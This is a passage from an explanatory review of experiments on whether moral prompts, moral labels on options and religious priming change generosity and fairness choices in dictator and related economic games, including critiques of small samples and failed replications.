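*Sticky Influence*, a 2026 working paper, put an unrelated task between two rounds of the same game to test which effects would last. Participants played either a dictator game with 100 cents or a trust game, in which whatever the first player sends is tripled and the second player decides how much to send back. Before the first round, some read a moral message and others faced a different intervention, such as a possible fine for low offers. The second round had no interventions.

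The moral message reminded dictators that chance had put them in that role, and asked them to "consider the moral and ethical aspects of your choice". According to the study's *Supplementary Figures and Tables*, those dictators gave 1.8 cents more than the control group in the first round and 3.2 cents more in the second. Neither difference was significant. The threat of a fine raised giving by about 7 cents in the first round, and by almost as much in the second, after the threat was removed.

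Women who had read the moral message gave 6.4 cents more in the second round, a statistically significant difference. But they had given only 1.7 cents more in the first round, when the message was in front of them, and a lasting effect should not be larger after the prompt has gone. The tables contain forty estimates for men and women, across five interventions, two games and two rounds, so one result like this could well be due to chance.

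The experiment is still only weak evidence against a lasting effect. The control group already gave 41 cents out of 100, close to an equal split, which left little room for a moral message to raise giving. Researchers also paid only five randomly chosen pairs, so generosity was unlikely to cost anyone much. With 663 dictators spread over six groups, the results don't rule out an effect of several cents.

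No published game experiment up to 2026 appears to have shown people a moral prompt and measured their giving days or weeks later. The closest is *Temporal dynamics of pro-social behavior* (Schmitz, 2025), in which participants played a dictator game with donations twice, either on the same day or a week apart, without a moral prompt. Donations fell in the second session in both cases.

Because of this decline, the missing experiment would need a control group that also returned for the later game. If prompted dictators gave less a week later than they had at first, some or all of the fall could have happened without a prompt. Researchers would therefore have to measure the gap between the groups rather than the change within either one.

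Outside games, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018), in *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, followed 691 households near Kyoto from summer 2012 to spring 2013. They tried two ways of getting people to use less electricity at the busiest times of day, when it is expensive to supply.

They randomly chose 154 households to receive a moral appeal, which said that society would need substantial energy savings during peak hours on very hot and very cold days. On the afternoon before each of these days, a text message asked them to reduce their use during certain hours. Another 384 households got no appeal but paid about two and a half to four times the usual price in the same hours. The remaining 153 formed the control group. Smart meters recorded each household's use every 30 minutes.

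The summer had 15 such days, which Ito and colleagues grouped in threes. The moral appeal cut peak use by 8% over the first three days, by about 3% over the next three, and by almost nothing after that. The households that paid higher prices used about 15% less on average, and their reduction shrank much less over time.

After a break of about three months, Ito and colleagues resumed the experiment for 21 winter days. The appeal again cut use by 8% at first, then quickly lost its effect, so the earlier loss had not been permanent. Psychologists call the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus habituation, and its return after a pause is one form of dishabituation. The pattern resembles that of the borrowers in Sierra Leone, whose repayments fell during each loan and recovered when the next one started.

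The fade also can't have the same cause as in a public goods game, where players see that others give less than they had hoped, because the text messages contained no information about what other households had saved. Each appeal had less effect than the one before, even though it was as recent and the need was as great.

When the messages stopped for good, the households that had received them used as much electricity as the control group. Households that had faced high prices kept using less. In a follow-up survey, they reported new habits in using air conditioners, heaters and other appliances. Ito and colleagues found no evidence that they had bought more efficient ones.

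Only 1,659 of the 40,710 customers Ito and colleagues wrote to agreed to take part, so these households may have been unusually interested in saving energy. If so, a moral appeal might have even less effect on other households. The result also may not apply to charity, because saving electricity takes repeated small efforts, while a charity usually asks for a single gift.

The effects of asking people to do something good can last much longer. In *Oops! I Did It Again*, Bruhin, Goette and colleagues randomly chose which blood donors to ask to donate, and followed the donors for up to 18 months. The request still affected how often people donated at least a year later.

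The request could have made people more motivated in general, or it could have led them to donate once and so form a habit. To tell these apart, Bruhin and colleagues also used rainfall, which changes how many people turn up on a given day but not how much they care about giving blood. If only motivation lasted, skipping a donation because of rain should not affect what people did months later. The results strongly favoured the habit explanation.

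This agrees with Heger and Slonim's finding that the first choice carries over rather than the nudge behind it. It may also explain why the effect of the electricity appeals disappeared, since they changed behaviour only slightly and for a few days, which gave people little chance to form a habit. Giving a stranger two extra cents in an online survey gives them even less. A moral question is therefore more likely to have an effect weeks later if it leads people to do something they will have the chance to repeat, such as giving blood, than if it only changes how they divide a few cents once.

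## Moral labels on the options

Human and Capraro changed people's choices by labeling the options "Fair" and "Unfair", without asking a moral question. Other experimenters have also kept the payoffs the same and changed only the names of the options. Participants learn nothing new about the money and have no earlier answer to stay consistent with, so a change in their choices helps to explain why a moral prompt could work.

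### Why words shouldn't matter if only money does

Economists often explain giving by assuming that people care about other people's money as well as their own. In some theories people dislike inequality, and in others they want the total to be larger. A simplified formula can combine the two ideas:

satisfaction = own money + a × others' money − b × average gap

Here a is how much a person values a cent that goes to someone else, and b is how much they dislike a one-cent gap between themselves and another player. A dictator who gives one cent loses that cent, gains a from the recipient's extra cent, and gains 2b because the gap narrows by two cents. Giving is worthwhile if a + 2b is more than 1, but normally only up to an equal split, since every further cent widens the gap. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, real gifts do cluster at nothing and at half.

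Economists call these theories outcome-based, because in them satisfaction depends only on who gets how much. They fit people's choices well in many games. The review describes a 2002 study by Charness and Rabin in which a concern for total welfare was consistent with 97% of choices, compared with 68% for pure self-interest.

Renaming an option changes neither the payoffs nor a and b, so the formula predicts the same choice as before. Theories of moral preferences add a term for how right a person considers each action, which a new name can change. The model Gächter and colleagues used has a similar term for appropriateness.

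Outcome-based theories can still explain some effects of wording when two people decide. Players cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in one called the "Wall Street Game", perhaps only because the name changes what they expect from their partner. Ellingsen and colleagues found in 2012 that this kind of effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other. Capraro and Rand (2018), whose paper shares the title *Do the Right Thing* with Dal Bó and Dal Bó's, removed the role of expectations about a partner's choice by using a game in which only one person decides.

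### The trade-off game

This was the original version of the trade-off game that Human and Capraro later used. The equal division gives all three players 13 cents. The other gives the chooser 15 cents, another player 23 and the last 13, so the total is larger but the split is unequal.

By the formula, the equal division is worth 13 + 26a to the chooser. The unequal one is worth 15 + 36a − 5b, where 5 is the average gap in cents between the chooser and the other players, since the chooser is 8 cents behind one and 2 cents ahead of the other. The chooser should therefore prefer the unequal division, which has the larger total, if 2 + 10a is more than 5b, regardless of how the options are labeled.

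Capraro and Rand recruited 498 people on Mechanical Turk. For some participants, they labelled the division with the larger total "to be nice" and the equal division "not to be nice". For others, they reversed the labels. When the larger total had the nice label, 5.6% chose equality, compared with 47.2% when equality had it.

The names also changed what people considered right. Capraro and Rand asked 369 other people to judge the game without playing it. When the option with the larger total had the nice name, 86.4% called it the morally right choice, and when the equal option had the nice name, 76.8% said that one was right.

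Each participant in the main experiments also played a prisoner's dilemma or a dictator game. People who give as dictators may have a high a, which favours the larger total, or a high b, which favours equality. Under outcome-based theories, givers could therefore lean towards either option, but renaming the options shouldn't reverse which one they lean towards. Capraro and Rand found that renaming the options did reverse it.

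| Behaviour in the other game | Option with the nice name | People who chose equality | People who chose the larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Equality | 49.1% | 22.7% |
| Share who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Larger total | 14.5% | 36.3% |
| Average share given by dictators | Equality | 40.1% | 18.7% |
| Average share given by dictators | Larger total | 17.2% | 30.0% |

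People who chose the option labeled as moral were more generous, whichever option had the label. Capraro and Rand conclude that giving comes from a general wish to do what is right, rather than from a fixed preference for equality or larger total payoffs.

The table shows that people who respond to moral words also tend to be generous in other games. This isn't evidence that a label raises giving in a later game, because the order of the games varied and many participants had already cooperated or given money before they saw the label.

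Some of the evidence for the reversal also comes from few people. When the larger total had the nice name, only about 14 people in the prisoner's dilemma comparison (p = 0.09) and 18 in the dictator game comparison (p = 0.04) chose equality. In another experiment, which used the names "more fair" and "more generous", about 30 people chose equality, and the same pattern was clearer. They gave 14.3% as dictators, while those who chose the "more generous" option gave 30.3% (p = 0.003).

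Capraro and Rand also tested whether the names affected choices because they suggested what most people do. They told some of 496 participants that four out of five earlier players had chosen equality, and told the rest that four out of five had chosen the larger total. Changing the name shifted the share choosing equality by 54 percentage points among those who saw the first message and by 37 among those who saw the second. Changing the message shifted that share only 12 points toward the reported majority choice under one name, and about 4 points away from it under the other.

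Capraro and Rand made no attempt to avoid a demand effect. A label like "nice" hints at what the experimenter approves of, and they say they wanted to study the effect of such hints. That is reasonable if the question is whether labels change choices. The demand effect matters more for the link with giving, since someone eager to please a researcher might both follow the label and hand over money. *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which labels worked as well in private as in public. This makes it less likely that people follow labels to impress others, but it doesn't rule out a wish to please the researcher.

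### Doing good and avoiding bad

The first trade-off game had a flaw. Under the formula, a purely selfish person (a = b = 0) prefers the larger total, because it pays the chooser 15 cents instead of 13. So when equality had the nice name, the people who ignored the label included selfish ones, who would also keep their money in the dictator game. Selfishness alone could produce that half of the pattern. It can't produce the other half, where the larger total had the nice name, because selfish people were then among those who followed the label and should have lowered that group's giving.

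Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, removed the chooser's financial stake by paying them 13 cents either way. The only difference left was whether one of the other two players got 13 or 23 cents. They also stopped telling participants that one of the divisions was already in place. In the original game, choosing the "nice" option always meant changing the existing division, so people who simply like to act could have looked moral.

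Tappin and Capraro gave one option a moral name and called the other "Option 2". Each participant saw one of four names: "be generous", "be ungenerous", "be fair" or "be unfair". The researchers predicted that people would react more strongly to "be unfair" than to "be fair", based on the well-known idea in psychology that bad things weigh more heavily than good ones.

Tappin and Capraro preregistered the experiment and analysed 784 participants from Mechanical Turk. The share choosing the larger total was 69.2% when the name favoured it and 39.9% when the name favoured equality. The good and bad names seemed to work about equally well, but the 95% confidence interval runs from the good names having half the effect of the bad ones to having 1.64 times the effect (in odds). Tappin and Capraro's conclusion that the wish to do good was just as powerful as the wish to avoid doing bad is therefore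 stronger than the data support.

All participants had played a 10-cent dictator game beforehand, so the label couldn't have influenced their giving. When the label favoured equality, participants who followed it had given an average of 3.40 cents, and those who didn't had given 2.38. When it favoured the larger total, the averages were 3.19 and 2.53. Both differences were statistically significant, and the reversal still appeared with the better design.

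But the gaps are fairly small. Even people who went against the label had given a stranger about a quarter of their money. Some of them probably had firm moral views that the label couldn't change, and others may simply care about how much strangers get. The experiment can't separate these groups, so it shows that wanting to do the right thing is part of why people give, but not that it is the main reason.

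Following the label also cost the chooser nothing, because both options paid them the same amount. A selfish person is indifferent between two options that both pay 13 cents, so the label could decide their choice even under an outcome-based theory. That indifference doesn't explain why the people who followed the label had been more generous. A harder test would make people give up money to follow the label.

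### Steal, take or donate

In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) tested moral labels with 567 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant played an all-or-nothing dictator game, deciding whether they or a stranger would get 50 cents. A single verb in the options differed between groups. One group chose between "Steal from the other participant" and "Don't steal from the other participant". Other groups saw "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost" instead of "steal". With "give", for example, the selfish option was "Don't give".

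To measure how the verbs sounded morally, a survey asked 221 other people to rate each action from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". Their answers were converted to a scale from −1 to 1. The moral gap is the generous action's rating minus the selfish action's, so a large gap means that the selfish option sounds much worse than the generous one.

| Verb | Share who let the stranger have the 50 cents | Moral gap, compared with "boost" |
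|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | 0 |
| Give | about 9% | +0.11 |
| Donate | about 12% | +0.16 |
| Demand | about 15% | +0.28 |
| Take | about 15% | +0.44 |
| Steal | 29.5% | +0.77 |

Capraro and Vanzo state the exact rates only for "boost" and "steal". The other rates follow from their regression coefficients, and the moral gaps follow from the regression coefficients in an earlier version of the paper.

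More people gave up the money when raters saw a wider moral gap between the labeled options. The raters had not made a choice themselves, so self-justification can't explain the pattern.

Most of the effect comes from the word "steal", which led to significantly more giving than each of the other five verbs. Among those five, the only clear differences were between "boost" and "demand" and between "boost" and "take". Each group had only about 95 people, so smaller differences would be hard to detect. Even when Capraro and Vanzo called the selfish option stealing, 70% of participants chose it.

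The ratings also can't prove that moral judgement links the verb to the choice. With only six verbs, any other property of the verbs that rises in roughly the same order would fit about as well. For instance, "steal" suggests that the money already belongs to the other person, while "boost" doesn't.

The earlier version of the paper makes the link between the verbs' ratings and giving look stronger than it is. It compares the verbs in pairs and reports that the ratings predict giving at exactly the same significance levels as the verbs themselves. This is inevitable because each verb has one average rating, so within a pair, knowing the rating is the same as knowing the verb. The published version omits these regressions and says only that the two patterns are very similar.

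Some people seem to know that such words work. In *Playing with words* (Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, 2021), 332 recipients chose which of the six descriptions a dictator would see. They chose "steal" more often than chance (one in six) and "boost" less often. In a follow-up, recipients who chose "steal" were more likely to expect the money than those who chose "boost". Another follow-up found that recipients picked "steal" more often than dictators did, which suggests they didn't choose it just because they liked the word.

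### Games where the explanation fits less well

If people cooperate out of a general wish to do what is right, those who follow moral labels should also cooperate more in other games. Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2020) tested this with a stag hunt in *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*. Each player chose between a safe 25 cents and a cooperative option, which paid both players 40 cents if both chose it but only 5 cents to someone who chose it alone.

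Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates, so the only risk in cooperating is that the partner won't. Cooperating pays more on average if the partner's chance of cooperating, p, is above 57%, since 40p + 5(1 − p) is then more than 25.

After the stag hunt, the 436 participants played the corrected trade-off game. The labels again had a strong effect, with 82.7% choosing the larger total when the label favoured it and 37.5% when the label favoured equality. But the people who followed the label had not cooperated more in the stag hunt.

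| Option with the moral name | Cooperated, among those who chose equality | Cooperated, among those who chose the larger total |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 59.3% | 72.8% |
| Larger total | 63.2% | 61.0% |

Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos conclude that a preference for larger totals drives cooperation in the stag hunt. Their evidence for this is weak, because cooperation was linked to choosing the larger total under only one of the labels, and that link was barely significant. They have better evidence against the moral explanation, because under both labels the differences were in the opposite direction to the one it predicts.

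They suggest that people see cooperation as more of a moral issue when it costs something. Of 87 other people they asked, 61% said cooperating was the morally right thing to do in the stag hunt, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. But a simpler explanation may be enough. A player's choice in a stag hunt should depend mostly on how far they trust their partner, and wanting to do the right thing doesn't help them judge that. The experiment also labeled only the trade-off game. A moral name for the cooperative option itself might still raise cooperation, if only by making each player more likely to expect it from the other.

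In the ultimatum game, proposers may offer more because they fear rejection, which has little to do with morality. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara compared this game with the impunity game, where proposers have no reason to fear rejection. A responder who rejects an offer in the impunity game loses their own share, but the proposer keeps the rest and never hears about the rejection.

The study recruited 1,200 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants, and analysed data from about 1,030 of them. Each participant divided 10 pence as a proposer and, as a responder, set the lowest offer they would accept. Half of them read the instruction "please decide according to what you think is morally right". This is a moral prompt rather than a label, but it tests the same explanation.

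| Average, in pence out of 10 | No instruction | Moral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, ultimatum game | 4.79 | 4.95 |
| Offer, impunity game | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Lowest acceptable offer, ultimatum game | 4.04 | 3.97 |
| Lowest acceptable offer, impunity game | 3.39 | 4.23 |

The instruction had a clear effect in the impunity game (p < 0.001 for both decisions) and no significant effect in the ultimatum game. For proposers, one reason is probably that 81% already offered half without an instruction, which left little room for an increase. This can't explain the result for responders, because only 47% insisted on half. Some may reject low offers out of spite, as Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara suggest, and a moral instruction gives a spiteful person no reason to ask for more.

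In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 1,542 people on Mechanical Turk, proposers who followed the label in a trade-off game also offered more in the impunity game but not in the ultimatum game. Unlike in the later experiment, responders who followed the label demanded more in both games, and to a similar extent.

Outcome-based theories also have the most trouble explaining the responders in the impunity game. Suppose the proposer offers 4 pence and keeps 6 whether or not the responder accepts. Accepting leaves a gap of 2 pence, while rejecting leaves the responder with nothing and a gap of 6. By the formula, rejecting is therefore worse for anyone who likes money or dislikes inequality, and it also shrinks the total. Yet 37% of responders insisted on half even without the instruction, and 56% did so after being told to decide by what was right.

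## When people disagree about what is right

Few people would say that keeping all 20 cents is more moral than sharing them with a stranger. Other divisions are harder to judge. One manager dividing a bonus budget might think it right to pay everyone the same, while another might think it right to spend the money where it does the most good. A moral prompt could make both managers less selfish and make them disagree more.

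*Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* (Kurschilgen, 2023) tested this in a Bonn laboratory with 640 participants, mostly students. Half of the participants played as dictators.

### Thirty-six choices

Each dictator made 36 choices between two divisions of tokens worth one euro cent each. Option A always gave the dictator 10 tokens more than option B. In one task, A gave the dictator 170 tokens and the recipient 70, while B gave them 160 and 88. Choosing B therefore cost the dictator 10 tokens and gave the recipient 18 more.

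The tasks came in four sets of nine. The recipient was poorer than the dictator in two sets and richer in the other two. In each pair, one set let the dictator pay to raise the recipient's income and the other let the dictator pay to lower it. This always cost the dictator 10 tokens, but the change in the recipient's income ranged from 12 to 84 tokens.

A selfish dictator always chooses A. People with moral ideals sometimes choose B, but they disagree about when:

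- Someone who values efficiency, meaning the largest total, pays to raise the recipient's income whether the recipient is poorer or richer.
- Someone who puts the poorest player first, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, pays only to raise the income of a poorer recipient.
- Someone who values equality pays to raise a poorer recipient's income and to lower a richer recipient's.

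In some sessions, participants first answered the question "Which of the two options (A or B) do you find morally right?" for all 36 tasks. Their answers were private and did not affect their pay. They learned whether they were dictators or recipients only after answering. The dictators then did the same 36 tasks for money, with their earlier answers on the screen.

Asking people what is right before they know their role makes it harder for them to choose whichever principle suits them. Barron, Stüber and van Veldhuizen (2022) found that people facing two moral motives prefer to follow the one that better fits their self-interest.

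Kurschilgen analysed 266 of the 320 dictators, excluding those who made inconsistent choices, such as paying 10 tokens to create 12 for the recipient but refusing to pay 10 to create 14. The share of consistent dictators was almost the same with and without the moral question, so the exclusions probably didn't distort the comparison.

### More sacrifice and more disagreement

Some dictators also saw what earlier dictators had chosen in each task. The table shows the results with and without this information.

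| | No moral question | Moral question | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given up | 37 | 71 | 0.005 |
| Tokens given up, with information about others | 32 | 60 | 0.006 |
| Spread of choices | 33 | 44 | 0.002 |
| Spread of choices, with information about others | 28 | 37 | 0.027 |

The tokens given up are totaled over all 36 tasks, so dictators went from choosing B about four times to about seven. The computer paid out one task from each set of nine, so their expected loss rose only from about 4 cents to about 8.

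In the two sets where the recipient was richer, the spread of choices rose by 33% after the moral question. Kurschilgen calls this increase polarisation. Efficiency and equality conflict in these sets, because raising the recipient's income is more efficient but lowering it is more equal. The spread is the standard deviation of choices, with tokens spent on raising the recipient's income counted as positive and tokens spent on lowering it as negative.

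The information showed that in every task, most earlier dictators (53% to 99%) had chosen the selfish option. This gave people an excuse to be selfish, but it did not significantly change the sacrifice or the spread. Both were somewhat lower with the information, as they would be if people conformed a little. Only 39 dictators answered the moral question without the information and 44 with it, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

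Kurschilgen suggests that percentages for each of 36 tasks may have been too much to take in. The percentages may also have disappointed people who expected others to be generous and pleasantly surprised people who expected selfishness. Those reactions could cancel out, but he didn't ask what people had expected. The type of information may matter too, since Human and Capraro did change choices by reporting what others considered right instead of what others had done.

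### Why stronger ideals push people apart

Kurschilgen's model assumes that three things pull on a person's choice: the option that earns them the most, what their group typically does and their own moral ideal. The further the choice is from any of these, the less satisfied the person is, and satisfaction falls with the square of the distance. The best choice is where the three pulls balance:

M × (choice − selfish option) + N × (choice − group norm) + I × (choice − own ideal) = 0

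M, N and I are how much the person cares about money, about fitting in and about their ideal. Solving for the choice gives a weighted average:

choice = (M × selfish option + N × group norm + I × own ideal) / (M + N + I)

Suppose two dictators each face a richer recipient. One thinks it right to spend 60 tokens on raising the recipient's income (+60), and the other thinks it right to spend 60 on lowering it (−60). The selfish option is 0, and the group norm is also 0 because most people keep their tokens. If M is 2 and N and I are both 1, each dictator moves a quarter of the way from 0 to their ideal, so they choose +15 and −15, 30 tokens apart.

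Now a moral question raises I from 1 to 3. Each dictator goes halfway to their own ideal, one to +30 and the other to −30. Both are less selfish, giving up 30 tokens instead of 15, but they are now 60 tokens apart instead of 30. If they had shared the ideal of +60, both would have moved from +15 to +30 and still agreed.

Information about other people could undo this. If it raised N from 1 to 7, the two dictators would be back at +15 and −15. But it could also raise I by making people notice the gap between what others do and what they themselves think is right, as Krupka and Weber's focusing effect suggests.

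In the example, the sacrifice and the spread between the dictators both double. The model predicts that they grow by the same proportion if everyone has the same weights and the group norm is selfish. In Bonn, the sacrifice rose by 92% but the spread rose by only 33%, so the model correctly predicts that both increase but not the sizes of the increases.

One possible reason is that people differ in how much they care about their ideals, which Kurschilgen acknowledges the model leaves out. Suppose each person either follows their ideal completely or ignores it, and the question multiplies the number who follow it by 1.92. The total sacrifice then rises by the same factor. But if the ideals are roughly balanced between raising and lowering the recipient's income, the standard deviation rises by a factor of only √1.92, or about 39%, which is much closer to the result.

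This rough calculation suggests that the question may have led some people to start acting on their ideals, rather than making everyone a little less selfish. The individual choices could help test this, and the data and code have been public since February 2026 in the *Replication Package for "Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments"* (2026).

### What people called right and what they did

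The 83 dictators who answered the moral question disagreed about what was right. Of these, 47% leaned towards efficiency, 18% put the poorest player first, 18% leaned towards equality and 14% thought the selfish option was right every time. Only 30% matched one of the three unselfish ideals in every task.

People with the most extreme views disagreed about how to treat someone richer. Those who fully supported efficiency thought it right to accept 100 tokens instead of 110 so that the richer person would get 204 instead of 120. Those who fully supported equality thought it right to accept 80 instead of 90 so that the richer person would get 96 instead of 180.

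When real money was involved, most dictators did less than they had called right.

| Dictators' moral opinion | Tokens they thought it right to give up | Tokens they gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 137 | 96 |
| Equality | 129 | 66 |

Dictators who favoured efficiency or equality still leaned towards their ideal but spent less on it. Those who put the poorest player first also became more selfish but kept their ideal. All but one of the dictators who had called selfishness right acted exactly as they had said.

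Choices were less spread out than opinions, with a standard deviation of 40 tokens compared with 52, because self-interest pulls everybody towards the same option, whatever their ideal. Paying people for their choices made them more alike, while asking them about morality had the opposite effect.

On average, dictators who were asked the question gave up about 65 tokens, 37 fewer than they had called right, which implies they thought it right to give up about 102. Dictators who weren't asked gave up about 35. If both groups had similar opinions, the question raised the amount dictators gave up from about a third of what they thought right to nearly two-thirds.

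Some of that rise may have come from showing dictators their own answers next to each of their 36 choices, which made any contradiction easy to see. Comparing them with a group that answered the question but didn't see the answers again would have shown how much of the effect depended on the reminder.

People also may not have given their true opinions, since answers cost nothing. Kurschilgen argues that the answers were probably honest, because seeing what earlier dictators had done didn't change them. But someone who wanted to give a respectable answer would care about what others approve of, and the mostly selfish choices of earlier dictators reveal little about that.

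### Men and women

Much of the polarisation arose because men and women responded differently. Kurschilgen compared their choices with each ideal, after accounting for age, personality and attitudes to risk and trust.

Men who answered the moral question gave up about 47 more tokens than men who didn't, and their choices moved 46 tokens closer to the efficiency ideal. Women who answered it gave up about 18 more tokens than women who didn't, and their choices moved 25 tokens closer to the equality ideal, while men's hardly moved toward it.

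Without the question, men's and women's choices did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so the question seems to have brought out a difference that was otherwise barely visible. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because there were only 83 prompted dictators, men and women combined, and gender was one of several characteristics that Kurschilgen could have examined.

Capraro (2020) supports part of the pattern with a much larger dataset of 6,955 decisions in the trade-off game. Women chose equality over a larger total more often than men did, and the difference was especially large when the names of the options suggested that equality was the right choice.

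### One's own group and the other group

People can also disagree about whether it is right to help their own group first or to treat everyone alike. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2020), in *"Do the right thing" for whom?*, cite research that found "help your group" to be a moral rule across 60 societies. An instruction to do what is right could therefore make people favour their own group more.

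Bilancini and colleagues recruited 502 people in the United States through Prolific and preregistered the experiment. Half answered five questions about moral issues, such as abortion and the death penalty. The other half answered five about everyday tastes, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Each participant's own group consisted of people who had given the same answer as the participant to at least three of the five questions.

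Participants then divided 100 points, worth 50 pence, in three situations:

- between themselves and a member of their own group
- between themselves and a member of the other group
- between a member of each group, with nothing for themselves

They made all three decisions once without a moral prompt, and then again with the instruction "Do what you think is morally right".

| Average points | No instruction | Moral instruction |
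|---|---|---|
| Given to a member of their own group, out of their own money | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Given to a member of the other group, out of their own money | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| Given to the other group's member, when dividing between the two groups | 37.5 | 42.8 |

Participants gave more to both groups after the instruction, but the increase was larger for the other group. When they were dividing their own money, the gap in favour of their own group fell from 7.0 points to 3.8. When they had nothing at stake, they gave the other group's member 12.5 points less than an equal share before the instruction and 7.2 points less after it. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

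People grouped by moral opinions favoured their own group more than people grouped by tastes did, but the instruction reduced favouritism by similar amounts in both cases.

Across both kinds of decision, 20.5% of participants favoured their own group less after the instruction, 7.3% favoured it more and 72.2% didn't change. Those who favoured it more were more likely to be religious than those who favoured it less (p = 0.007), but these two sets of participants didn't differ significantly in gender, politics or views on abortion.

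The 7.3% may not all have been acting on a moral belief in loyalty. Some people give different answers when they face the same decision twice, and Bilancini and colleagues had no control group that repeated the decisions without the instruction. They point out that participants who moved towards their own group with their own money also tended to do so when dividing between the two groups, which is unlikely if the changes were independent accidents. But a careless participant could have been careless both times.

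Accidental changes would also account for some of the 20.5%. If accidents are equally likely in both directions and explain all the changes in the less common direction, about 13% of participants became fairer because of the second round. The moral instruction always came second, so part of that 13% could come from simply making the decisions again.

Here the instruction made participants more alike rather than polarising them, and the standard deviation of favouritism fell by about a fifth in both kinds of decision. This fits the model if most people shared an ideal, probably an equal split, and the instruction moved them towards it from different starting points. In Bonn, an equal split wasn't available and people had conflicting ideals. Whether a moral prompt increases disagreement therefore probably depends on how much people already disagree about the right answer.

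### Giving up money without helping anyone

In Bonn, unlike in an ordinary dictator game, a dictator could give up money to make the recipient poorer. The table shows the average result if dictators followed each ideal perfectly, added up over the four tasks that counted for payment.

| Ideal | Tokens the dictator gives up | Recipient's income | Both players' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 500 | 1,010 |
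| Poorest player first | 10 | 539 | 1,039 |
| Efficiency | 20 | 577 | 1,067 |
| Equality | 20 | 500 | 990 |

A dictator who follows equality perfectly pays 20 tokens, as much as one who follows efficiency, but leaves recipients with the same average income as a selfish dictator would. The payment only moves income from richer recipients to poorer ones.

Most prompted dictators didn't go that far, and many more of them leaned towards efficiency than towards equality. Recipients as a whole therefore probably gained from the moral question, but by less than the near doubling of dictators' sacrifice suggests. Measuring only how much dictators gave up would count a token spent on lowering someone's income as generosity.

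Responders who demanded more in the impunity game after a moral instruction were prepared to make a sacrifice that helped nobody. In a separate experiment with the same game, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara gave participants a questionnaire about their moral values. People who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity demanded higher offers, while those who put more weight on care and fairness accepted lower ones. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the effect of an appeal to morality depends on which values it brings to mind.

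Kurschilgen raises the possibility that moral appeals could make it harder to reach agreement, for example in wage negotiations, because self-interest gives people some common ground that moral ideals don't. His experiment can't test this, since dictators don't need anyone's agreement. A bargaining game could test it by pairing people with different ideals, asking some pairs a moral question first, and comparing how often pairs in each group fail to reach a deal.

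## Moral reminders that failed in larger tests

Psychologists have also tried moral reminders other than direct questions, and some of the best known had large effects in small experiments. When researchers repeated two of these experiments with many more people, the effects disappeared. A large test of messages about other people's honesty also found no effect.

### Religious words before a dictator game

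*God Is Watching You* (Shariff and Norenzayan, 2007) tested whether thinking about God makes people more generous, even if they don't notice what prompted the thought. Fifty students at the University of British Columbia took part, each alone in a room. Half unscrambled ten sentences, dropping one word from each, so that "felt she eradicate spirit the" became "she felt the spirit". Five of the sentences contained a religious word, such as "divine", "sacred" or "prophet". The other students did no word task. Each student then got ten one-dollar coins and decided how many to leave for a stranger, who was actually working with the researchers.

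Students who had unscrambled the sentences left $4.22 on average, and the others left $1.84. In the first group, 52% left exactly half, compared with 12% in the second.

The control group had done no word task, so any word task might have had this effect. Shariff and Norenzayan therefore ran a second experiment with 75 adults from Vancouver, all of whom unscrambled sentences. Those who saw religious words left $4.56, and those who saw neutral words left $2.56. A third group saw words about secular institutions that enforce moral rules, such as "jury", "police" and "contract", and left $4.44. So the effect didn't seem to depend on religion.

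Almost nobody connected the word task with generosity when the researchers asked afterwards, so a demand effect is less likely than with an explicit question. But the effect is suspiciously large. Religious words raised the share of money given by 24 and 20 percentage points, while asking people directly what is morally right raised it by about 8. It would be odd if a hint that people barely notice worked more than twice as well as a question they have to answer.

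Small groups make such exaggerated results likely. With 25 people per group, the gap in the second experiment had to be at least $1.60 to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 80 cents, or 8 percentage points, any significant estimate would have been at least twice as large as the true effect.

### Repeating the religious word task

Gomes and McCullough published a preregistered replication with 650 participants in 2015. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018) describes its results and adds two experiments. The table shows average giving as a share of the money.

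| Experiment | Participants | Control group | Religious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2007 | 50 | 18.4% | 42.2% |
| Vancouver adults, 2007 | 50 of the 75 | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| First repeat, 2015 | 650 in all | 44.9% | 42.8% |
| Online repeat, 2018 | 489 | 28.4% | 26.7% |

In the 2015 repeat, people who saw religious words gave about as much as in the original experiments, but the control group gave much more than before. Shariff and Norenzayan replied that this made the test unfair, because religious words are supposed to make selfish people less selfish, and these participants were already splitting the money almost equally without them.

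The reply has some merit, but people in that control group differed widely in how much they gave. If nobody had given more than half, an average of $4.49 would allow a standard deviation of about $1.50 at most, but the actual figure was $3.49. Many people must therefore have given more than half, and many others far less. Those who gave far less could have given much more, yet religious words did not raise the average.

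The online repeat addresses the objection better. Billingsley and colleagues ran it on Mechanical Turk, where dictators could be confident that nobody would identify them, and gave each dictator $1 to divide. The control group gave 28%, within the 14% to 33% range of the experiments before 2015. The religious words still made no difference (g = −0.05, interval from −0.23 to 0.12).

To check whether this was evidence of no effect or just a lack of evidence, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if religious words raise giving with how probable they are if the words do nothing. The result depends on how large an effect they expected, so they tried three sets of assumptions. The data were about 7 to 17 times more probable if the words did nothing.

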